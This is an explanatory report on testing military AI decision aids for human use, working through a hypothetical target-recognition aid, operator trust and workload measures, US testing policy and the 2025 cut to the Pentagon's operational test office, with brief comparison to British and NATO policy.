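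A second mismatch appears only when someone adds up the operator's work. If the aid produces 90 labels an hour and each takes 40 seconds to check, checking fills the hour and leaves no time to monitor the aid. The army could add a second operator, or show the first one only the 45 highest-ranked vehicles. But showing fewer vehicles changes another row of the table, because the aid's ranking would then decide which vehicles a person looks at, and the commander could not move a vehicle up the list if nobody had seen it.

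According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), testers can often assess a planned way of using a system before anyone has chosen an AI model. The calculation above, for example, needs only a stopwatch and a rough estimate of the number of labels. CDAO wants programmes to submit their function allocation for evaluation as part of an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is fit for its purpose. Writing down this division of work makes leftover allocation harder to overlook.

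A badly written contract can still undo a sensible division of work. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical chemical-weapons detector whose developers are rewarded for catching attacks. They train it to put avoiding missed attacks above almost everything else, so it raises more false alarms, possibly until nobody can use it. If the army rewarded the aid's developers only for the share of armoured carriers it found, they would similarly be encouraged to build an aid that labels school buses as carriers. The operator, whose hour was already full, would then have more wrong labels to reject.

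### Bringing in users before the software exists

Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026), researchers at the German Aerospace Center, describe this early stage in some detail in *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*. They designed a display for a fighter pilot who directs several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit, an arrangement called manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T). In their example mission, each fighter pilot is responsible for four uncrewed aircraft, and an AI planning system supports everyone involved.

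The researchers first studied how pilots manage missions now by interviewing German Air Force pilots, holding workshops with them and sitting in on mission management courses. Pilots still plan with paper and pencil. They can switch to another plan in flight only if somebody prepared it before take-off, so their plans are simple and rather rigid. In the researchers' concept, the AI tracks measures such as risk and available resources during the mission. When a measure goes outside its preset limits, the AI offers several new plans, and the pilot picks one or adapts it.

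The researchers next listed the human-factors questions under the headings of human, technology and organisation. The organisational questions resemble those in the function allocation table and include which person or machine has the authority to decide in each situation.

Then they worked with pilots on an abstraction hierarchy, a layered description of a mission that runs from its overall purpose down to details such as the timing of each task. The hierarchy determined what the display shows and when. One section of the display is a map. Another shows each plan as three progress bars and a set of icons. The icons are normally white or grey, and turn yellow or red when a value goes outside its limits. The pilot can click on an icon to see its details in a third section.

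German Air Force pilots reviewed a mock-up in a workshop. They liked the layout and understood the bars and icons, but found the risk information too detailed and wanted the map to show more. They disliked the text-based task schedule and asked for something closer to a map. They also wanted to give the AI standing instructions, such as "Always keep 50% of UAV within X miles to ownship", which would keep half the uncrewed aircraft near the pilot's own. Engineers could easily have missed that request, and it is much cheaper to add to a mock-up than to a finished aircraft.

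The workshop could not show whether the display helps pilots make better decisions. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues plan to revise the design and then evaluate it more formally in a flight simulator. Their conclusion that this kind of process "will ensure the success" of future systems therefore goes well beyond their evidence, though their group had good results in earlier simulator studies of displays for monitoring drones. The pilots wanted the uncrewed aircraft to fly as autonomously as possible, to keep their own workload down. Endsley's automation conundrum suggests that this could leave them less aware of what the aircraft are doing, so the designers need to test that preference.

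The army could do something similar for its target-recognition aid in an afternoon by showing printed screenshots to a few drone operators. If the operators say the aid "recognised" a vehicle when it only chose the closest of four types, the designers have found a dangerous false belief before writing any code.

### The thirteen concepts

Once a working version exists, testers can look for the 13 concepts in CDAO's guide, which are grouped by stages of the OODA loop. The Department of Defense summarises the recommended test for each. The right-hand column applies these to the target-recognition aid.

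| Stage | Concept | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | Find out how operators think the aid works, and whether they can predict its labels |
| | Boundary awareness | Check that operators know where the aid fails, such as in snow |
| | Situation awareness | Measure what operators know about the area, without relying only on their own ratings |
| | Information quality: objectivity | Compare the accuracy and uncertainty of the labels with what operators need |
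| | Information quality: utility | Check that the labels help operators complete their task |
| | Information quality: interpretability | Check that operators understand the labels during realistic spikes in workload |
| | Explainable AI | Measure whether the aid's reasons for a label improve decisions |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Compare when operators rely on the aid with when it is right |
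| | Emergence | Let crews use the aid freely, and follow up unexpected behaviour |
| | Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions, within safety limits |
| Act | Function allocation | Evaluate the written division of tasks |
| | Usability | Test each part during development, and the whole system in realistic operations |
| | Training quality | Assess it on typical operators |

The grouping is loose. Workload affects what operators notice as much as what they decide, and function allocation comes near the end of the list although designers need it first. The list is more useful as a checklist. A programme that tests only whether operators find the screens easy to use covers one of the 13 concepts, and operators can still accept wrong labels on screens they find easy to use.

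### Measuring what operators know and notice

Testers can measure an operator's mental model of the aid by showing the operator a scene, asking what label the aid will give it, and then running the aid. If the aid labels 80 of 100 scenes correctly, an operator who always predicts the correct label scores 80% overall without knowing anything about the aid's failures, so testers should score the 20 failures separately. They should also include objects that are not on the aid's list of vehicles. An operator who predicts "I don't know" for a school bus mistakenly believes that the aid will say so when an object is not on its list.

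The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s, is a well-known method for measuring situation awareness. Testers stop a simulation at a moment the operator can't anticipate, blank the screens and ask questions, then compare the answers with the simulation's record. The questions cover perception ("How many vehicles are in the village?"), understanding ("Which of them are moving together?") and prediction ("Which will reach the bridge first?"). An operator who answers only the first correctly may be reading labels without understanding how the battle is developing.

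SAGAT interrupts the work by stopping the simulation, and blanking the screens tests memory, when in practice an operator might do well just by knowing where to look. It also needs a simulator, because testers can't pause a drone in flight. Asking operators how aware they felt is cheaper, but people are poor judges of their own awareness. The Department of Defense therefore repeats CDAO's advice to go beyond self-report, and warns testers not to promise this measurement if the programme won't fund it.

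Workload is easier to ask about, because how demanding a task feels is part of what testers want to know. NASA's Task Load Index has people rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. In the simplest version, testers average the six ratings. An operator of the aid might give 80 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 90 for time pressure, 75 for effort, 35 for frustration and 40 for performance. The average is only 55, even though time pressure is close to the maximum. Testers should therefore look at the separate ratings before telling a commander that the workload is moderate.

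Testers also need scores from when the radio fails, when the aid labels everything in view, and when almost nothing happens all night. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing also calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which could include measures such as heart rate. These can pick up changes during a task that operators don't remember afterwards, but a fast heartbeat alone does not show whether the aid or the enemy caused it.

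### An example of calibrated trust

The Department of Defense distinguishes trust, which is a belief, from reliance, which is what an operator does. Testers can observe reliance directly by recording which labels operators accept.

In a hypothetical trial, two comparable groups of operators each see 200 labels, 160 correct and 40 wrong. One group uses the original display, and the other uses a redesigned one that shows the closest alternative label and marks blurred images.

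| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted, out of 160 | 152 (95%) | 148 (92.5%) |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 40 | 28 (70%) | 8 (20%) |
| Right decisions, out of 200 | 164 (82%) | 180 (90%) |

The aid is equally accurate in both columns, but the redesign prevents 20 wrong labels from getting through. Someone who accepted every label without looking would have made 160 right decisions. Checking the labels added only four more with the original display, but 20 with the new one.

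With the redesign, operators also reject 12 correct labels instead of eight. It prevents five wrong acceptances for every extra wrong rejection, so it is worth having unless a wrong rejection does more than five times as much harm as a wrong acceptance. That could happen if another drone checks every accepted label before anyone fires, while a rejected carrier goes on to attack friendly troops. The redesign may also slow operators down, which testers would have to count against it. Five more seconds per label would add almost 17 minutes over the 200 labels.

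The evidence is also stronger for the benefit than for the drawback. A fall from 70% to 20% is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 40 wrong labels, unless a few unusual operators caused most of it. A difference of four in 160 could easily be due to chance.

#### Why a trust survey would miss it

A single rating of trust in the aid cannot separate trust in its correct labels from trust in its wrong ones, and the redesign changed trust in the wrong labels much more. If testers had only asked operators to rate their trust from 1 to 7, the average might have been 5.5 with the original display and 5.3 with the new one, and the redesign would have seemed to do nothing or make matters slightly worse.

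A survey could even lead the programme to choose the worse display. Operators accept 180 labels in total with the original and 156 with the redesign. A manager who takes high trust as a sign of success might see the rating fall and cancel the redesign.

Testers also have to compare each decision with the label it concerned, because an operator whose acceptance rate matches the aid's accuracy may still be accepting the wrong labels. The aid is right 80% of the time. An operator who accepted a random 80% of its labels would, on average, accept 128 correct labels and 32 wrong ones, and reject 8 wrong ones. That makes 136 right decisions, compared with 160 for someone who accepted everything.

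#### What behaviour can't explain

The acceptance record does not show why operators accepted 70% of the wrong labels with the original display. They may have believed the labels, lacked time to check them, or wanted to avoid the form the software required after each rejection. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, training operators on when to trust the labels would not help if they were accepting them to avoid the form.

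A questionnaire can show whether the operators trusted the aid, and the Task Load Index can show whether they felt rushed. Interviews are the most likely way to discover the form, because testers would not have thought to ask about it in a questionnaire. But people can sincerely misremember why they did something, so testers need to check the explanation against behaviour. If testers remove the form and operators still accept 28 wrong labels, the form was probably not the main cause.

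CDAO lists behavioural tests, surveys and interviews as ways to measure its concepts. The Department of Defense adds that testers can infer little from a good outcome about other situations unless they also know whether the team decided for valid reasons. For example, an operator who rejects a wrong label because the object's shadow has no gun barrel will probably reject the next wrong label too, but an operator who rejects every tenth label to look careful would catch a wrong one only by luck.

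#### The error rate in a test

The trial contained many errors because testers needed enough of them to study. If the aid were right 98% of the time, 200 labels would include about four errors, and testers would need 2,000 labels to see about 40. Planting extra errors would save time, but frequent errors keep operators suspicious, so the 20% in the table is probably too optimistic as a forecast. A longer trial with rare errors would be dull and expensive, but more realistic.

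### Ordinary crews and free play

American practice separates developmental testing, which helps engineers improve a design and checks it against technical specifications, from operational testing, which examines it in realistic missions. In the US Air Force, developmental testing centres on flight safety and operational testing on tactics and ways of operating, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF [Department of the Air Force] AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). The aid could meet its specification in developmental testing and still fail operational testing, perhaps because operators in a moving vehicle can't read its labels.

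The choice of test participants matters as much as the choice of setting. CDAO wants testers to assess training on representative users instead of engineers, contractors or "golden crews" (hand-picked teams of unusually skilled people). A golden crew might accept eight of the 40 wrong labels after a morning's training, while an ordinary crew accepts 20. If only the golden crew takes part, the army will expect fewer than half the errors it eventually gets. Engineers are also poor substitutes because they know that the aid must choose one of four vehicle types, which a new operator may not know.

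Golden crews are still useful because if even they can't catch the errors, more training is unlikely to solve the problem, and the designers should change the aid or the task.

Scripted tests check for problems that somebody has foreseen. In free-play testing, the operators, the opposing force and the aid can all act freely within safety limits, so the test may also reveal *emergent behaviour*, which is hard to predict from the separate parts. A test of the software alone would miss, for example, operators who start treating the aid's ranking as a list of jobs to finish and stop looking at the rest of the video. The opposing force might notice this and leave a few conspicuous decoys to keep them busy.

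Free play is hard to repeat, particularly with machine learning. The Department of Defense warns that very small differences in input can change a model's output, so testers may be unable to recreate the conditions of a failure exactly. They need to record the video, the labels and the operator's actions as they happen. They can then turn the decoy trick into a scripted test to see how many crews it fools.

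### Testing again after fielding

The aid's performance can change after the army starts to use it if the enemy paints its vehicles differently or the developers install an update. CDAO recommends fielding such systems in phases, monitoring them continuously and setting performance levels that trigger action. The Department of Defense's manual also requires operational testing to continue while a system is in use.

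An update can also leave operators with an outdated mental model. For example, the old version might label 80 of a standard set of 100 scenes correctly. If the new version corrects ten of the old errors but makes five new ones, it scores 85 and would pass a test of the model alone. Testers could give operators a prediction test on just those 15 scenes, which would take less than an hour and show whether they need a briefing or a full course.

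The test scenes must also stay unfamiliar. The Department of Defense requires an independent set of test data that testers don't share with developers, who could otherwise tune a model to pass. Operators can learn the answers too, so their prediction tests need new scenes from time to time.

Even when the software stays the same, operators may lose interest in the task as the aid takes over more of it, so CDAO suggests evaluating operators as well as the software after fielding. Helmer and colleagues argue that traditional human-factors methods need adapting for deployed AI systems that require continuing evaluation. SAGAT, for example, requires pausing the task to ask operators questions, which is not possible during a real mission. A unit could instead keep its acceptance records and have a second analyst recheck a random sample of labels each week. If the share of wrong labels that operators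 accept rose from 20% to 35%, the unit would know that something had changed, even if every operator still reported being careful.

### What the 2025 guidebook changes

In its February 2025 AI guidebook, the department brought CDAO's 13 concepts into developmental testing, when designs are still relatively cheap to change. It also asked testers to take several steps that matter for the people who use AI.

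Testers should report worst-case performance separately from the average. With most physical equipment, good results at one and three kilometres suggest good results at two. A machine-learning model may fail between conditions in which it succeeds, so the Department of Defense recommends searching for failures deliberately, using each test's results to choose the next test. These failures would also make good training material for operators, who otherwise have to discover them in combat.

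Testers should examine the person and the AI as a team as well as separately. The department proposes looking at whether they have compatible information about the situation, how they hand tasks to each other, and whether they have the resources they need, including attention. If an operator and an AI aid focus on the same conspicuous convoy, both may do well on their own tests but leave the rest of the valley unwatched. The department says these measures are still developing.

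When a design relies on a person to notice that the AI is misbehaving and step in, the Department of Defense wants testers to measure how quickly the information reaches that person. It says monitoring has to remain effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom. It also treats governability, one of its ethical principles for AI, as mainly a matter for human-machine testing. Testers would therefore need evidence that a stop button works and that a tired operator presses it in time.

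The guidebook is advice, so a programme manager who is short of time can ignore much of it. It leaves detailed treatment of generative AI to later editions, and the 2024 manual on operational testing excludes generative AI until suitable procedures mature, so neither offers a settled way to test something like the chatbot behind the false report on the Chinese ship. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it covers neither the chatbot nor the target-recognition aid.

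### Limits of measurement and design

Explanations of an AI's output are a popular remedy, but they can make decisions worse. The aid might highlight a vehicle's turret to explain why it chose "tank". An operator who sees something turret-shaped highlighted may become surer of a wrong label, as happened with explanations in several of the experiments Green reviewed. The model may also have relied on something the aid didn't highlight, such as the muddy track behind the vehicle. Even an accurate explanation can make operators complacent if it accompanies every label and they stop reading it. CDAO advises measuring how explanations affect decisions and mission performance. If highlighting raised the number of wrong labels accepted from 28 to 32, the designers should remove it, even if operators liked it.

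The measures also vary in maturity. Workload and situation awareness have established methods that have been used for decades. The Department of Defense reports that CDAO found no off-the-shelf measurements for explainable AI and emergence, and several other concepts need new survey scales. In the autonomy guidebook, the department describes its measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". A tester can write a new questionnaire in a day, but needs much longer to show that its scores predict what operators will do. Until then, a programme could report a score for each of the 13 concepts without knowing what some of the scores mean.

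An interface also can't make an unpredictable system predictable. If the aid labels a vehicle "armoured carrier" in one video frame and "fuel truck" in the next, though the frames look identical, no amount of experience will give the operator a reliable mental model of it. A display can warn the operator that the label is unstable, but it can't show which label is right.

Engineers can limit the damage with *runtime assurance*, in which software checks whether the AI is dependable for the current input and, if not, switches to a simpler, more dependable alternative. The aid, for example, might hide its label and let the operator identify the vehicle from the video. The Department of Defense cautions that such arrangements need their own tests, including tests of attention, fatigue and response time when the alternative is a person. In bad weather the aid might hide 30 labels an hour. The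 operator would then have to identify the 30 hardest vehicles unaided, and the army would have to revise its function allocation table to allow time for that work.

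## Do armed forces do this work in practice?

American rules already require much of the work that would make the target-recognition aid safer to use. Public evidence suggests that programmes do this work unevenly, and in 2025 the Department of Defense cut the office best placed to notice when programmes fail to do it.

### What the US rules require

A 2008 act, reproduced with its later amendments in the U.S. Code's *Defense Acquisition Workforce* chapter, requires in one sentence that the secretary of defense "coordinate and manage human systems integration activities" throughout the department's acquisition programmes. The original act also required the secretary to put a senior official in charge, but the current text does not. Because the duty falls on the secretary, a programme manager who neglects HSI does not break this law. The sentence also sets no standard for judging how well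 the secretary coordinates.

Department policy sets programme managers' obligations, mainly through Instruction 5000.95, which requires them to plan for HSI and gives them tasks in each of its seven domains. The instruction runs to 16 pages, while the rule it replaced had two, according to *Updates on Human Systems Integration Governance and Responsibilities for Department of Defense* (DeLuca, 2023), a presentation by one of the department's engineering directors. The presentation also lists the HSI requirements in related policies. The right-hand column of the table applies these requirements to the target-recognition aid.

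| Policy | What it requires | What the army might do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 5000.01, on acquisition | Start planning for HSI early in a programme | Study how drone operators work before choosing a model |
| Instruction 5000.88, on engineering | Use human-centred design and check it often with the people who will use it | Show operators each new version of the screen |
| Instruction 5000.89, on testing | Include users in live tests of the whole system | Run a trial from the drone to the guns with an ordinary crew |
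| Instruction 5000.91, on support | Use feedback from operations to plan the system's upkeep | Revise training when operators accept more wrong labels |

These policies bind programme managers but mostly regulate process. A programme could write its HSI plan, hold every user trial and still field a display on which operators accept 70% of the wrong labels. The department can also change its own instructions without Congress's approval.

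Responsibility at the top is divided too. The law puts the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in charge of managing HSI for the secretary, while the under secretary for research and engineering develops the policy. In 2023 the department's HSI steering committee had three chairs, and according to DeLuca none came from the acquisition office. The offices may cooperate well, but it is unclear which would be accountable for a neglected programme.

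### What programmes do

CDAO's 2024 guide acknowledges that HSI is often an afterthought in test strategies. In 2023, the National Academies' study of AI testing urged the Air Force to give HSI more weight. These are informed judgements, but they don't measure how many programmes neglect HSI.

DeLuca gives examples of problems that such neglect can cause. The user interface on a US warship contributed to its sailors' confusion in a collision, and the cameras on the KC-46A tanker could not reliably show its operators the end of the refuelling boom. He also describes a success, an Army app for directing artillery fire. Its designers worked with users early and fixed two safety problems that could have led to friendly fire. They also identified 33 user needs, which the Army accepted for future versions. An official who promotes HSI chose these cases, so they show that HSI can matter but not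 how often programmes get it right.

In *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, Ratanaphruks (2026) scored ten military software programmes on how far they built human factors into contracts, development and the finished product. She concluded that programmes carry out HSI policy unevenly. Her main explanation is that when a contract does not ask for human-factors work, a company that includes it raises its price and makes its bid less competitive. For example, a company that offers the aid for $52 million, including $2 million of trials with soldiers, may lose to one that offers it for $50 million without them.

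She also writes that formal reviews may come too rarely to guide software that changes every few weeks, and that traditional defence contractors tend to treat human factors as a compliance matter with little influence on the design.

Programmes that used newer, faster purchasing routes tended to score higher, partly because the score gives credit for the purchasing route. A more informative result is that programmes with better contracts and development practices also tended to have better reported outcomes, such as fewer complaints about usability. But ten programmes are too few to establish a cause, and faults in the newer ones have had less time to appear. Ratanaphruks relied on public sources and works as a consultant to defence contractors, who have an interest in how the Pentagon buys software.

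The Army's artillery software, AFATDS, was an exception in Ratanaphruks's sample. It came from more traditional contractors but scored well on development and outcomes. She credits this to regular sessions with soldiers and to specialists from MANPRINT, the Army's HSI programme. A manager who wants to do this work apparently doesn't need a new purchasing route.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has found a similar weakness in policy. In December 2025 it recommended that the department revise its testing policies to require early involvement of testers, repeated testing and continuing input from users. The department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and did not agree with one. The department had not addressed any of them by August 2026, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) signed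 by members of the armed services committees. The recommendations cover weapons in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

### The cut to the operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after several scandals over poorly tested weapons. Its reports matter for HSI because they have described problems users had in operational tests.

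On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end its contractor support. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by citing an internal review that found redundant and "non-statutory" functions, meaning work that no law required. Hegseth said these functions slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops.

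Published figures for the office's earlier size differ. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports 126 authorised civilian posts. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. The order cut the civilian workforce by 63% to 76%, depending on the starting figure. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the changes by area, starting from 89 posts, and shows a partial recovery.

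| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber team regained almost all its posts, while the land team had only about a quarter of its former number. The land team would probably handle a target-recognition aid for an artillery battery. The office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, although it is unclear from the name how much of the directorate's work concerned AI.

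The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or the end of testing. By GAO's figures, the office had about three programmes for each civilian post before the cut, nearly six at the lowest point and just under four after the partial recovery. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months.

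GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. It did not identify a weapon where this had happened. Such a case might be hard to find, because the people who would have documented the problem may no longer be there.

Congress has objected to the cut but has not restored the posts. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026) describes a statement of support from lawmakers that January as a formal warning without legal force. Lawmakers also asked for a report within 60 days on the effects of the cut, but the office had not submitted it by May.

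The office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to Senator Warren's office. Ratanaphruks used several of these reports as evidence of how well software worked for soldiers. Without them, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether programmes are following the HSI rules.

### The case for speed

"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025, as quoted by Military Times. In other words, the department should accept more failed purchases so that soldiers spend less time fighting without equipment they need. This is a serious argument, and the AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 follows the same reasoning in aiming to remove barriers to adoption.

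An invented example shows when this is right. Suppose a system that warns of drone attacks would save two soldiers a month, but there is a 10% chance that its display has a flaw that would eventually kill 50. A six-month trial that was certain to find the flaw would save five lives on average, but 12 soldiers would die because of the delay. The army should therefore field the system at once and test it while it is in use. If a one-month trial could find the same flaw, it would still save five lives on average and only two soldiers would die because of the delay, so the army should wait.

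Arguments for speed therefore often support faster and earlier testing, which is close to what GAO recommended in December 2025. Earlier testing needs testers who are available when a programme starts, and an office with fewer staff may find that harder to provide. Removing a barrier is harmless if it is a form that nobody reads, but dropping a night trial with tired operators could remove the only chance to discover that they miss the alarm.

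Fast programmes may involve users more than slow ones, as Ratanaphruks's scores suggest, but contact with users does not replace independent testing. A developer who asks soldiers whether they like a screen has little reason to insert 40 wrong labels and count how many the soldiers accept. In February 2026 the test office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a route for fielding equipment quickly. The office's staff warned GAO that the armed services could use such routes to avoid operational testing.

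The Autonomous Warfare Command, which the department announced in September 2026, could help or hinder HSI. It would give designers one group of experienced operators to consult and one place to collect reports of confusing behaviour. But if its commanders judge success by how many systems they field, they will have the same incentive as other programme managers to postpone HSI.

### No common standard for checking AI output

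It is unclear whether testers still use CDAO's 2024 guide. The Department of War's 2025 guidebook on testing AI during development keeps the guide's 13 concepts. The department's HSI page links to the general 2022 HSI guidebook but does not mention CDAO's guide, so a tester who started there could easily miss the only one of these documents written specifically about HSI for AI.

People who use AI output in their daily work have even less guidance. Officials told Lillis and Cohen in September 2026 that the military has no single standard for checking it. One command could require analysts to trace every AI-written claim to its source, while another asks them only to read the text for obvious mistakes. A commander who receives a report from elsewhere may not know which check it went through.

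A common standard could be short. It could require every report to name the person who checked it and to include the labels and links to evidence that the false report about the Chinese ship lacked. The person checking would still need enough time to do it properly.

### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence has a general policy on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Its first part is a directive, which the ministry's staff must follow. The directive puts five ethical principles into practice, including human-centricity and understanding, and makes designated senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation. The ministry has a separate directive on human factors integration, the British name for much the same work as HSI.

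Like Instruction 5000.95, JSP 936 is internal policy, not legislation, so the ministry can revise it. The main difference is that JSP 936 combines human-centred requirements and AI in one binding document, while in the United States the binding HSI instruction covers all kinds of equipment and the detailed advice on HSI for AI is optional. The British arrangement makes it harder for an AI team to assume that human factors are somebody else's job, but a clear directive does not guarantee that programmes have the specialists to carry it out.

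NATO contributes mostly research and political commitments. One of its research groups has studied HSI as a way to keep meaningful human control over AI-based systems, and member countries can use or ignore the results. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to principles of responsible use, including that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but lets each country decide how to apply them. NATO's technical standards generally bind only the countries that agree to adopt them. American and British officers at the same headquarters could therefore work from the same AI-generated target list under different rules for checking it.
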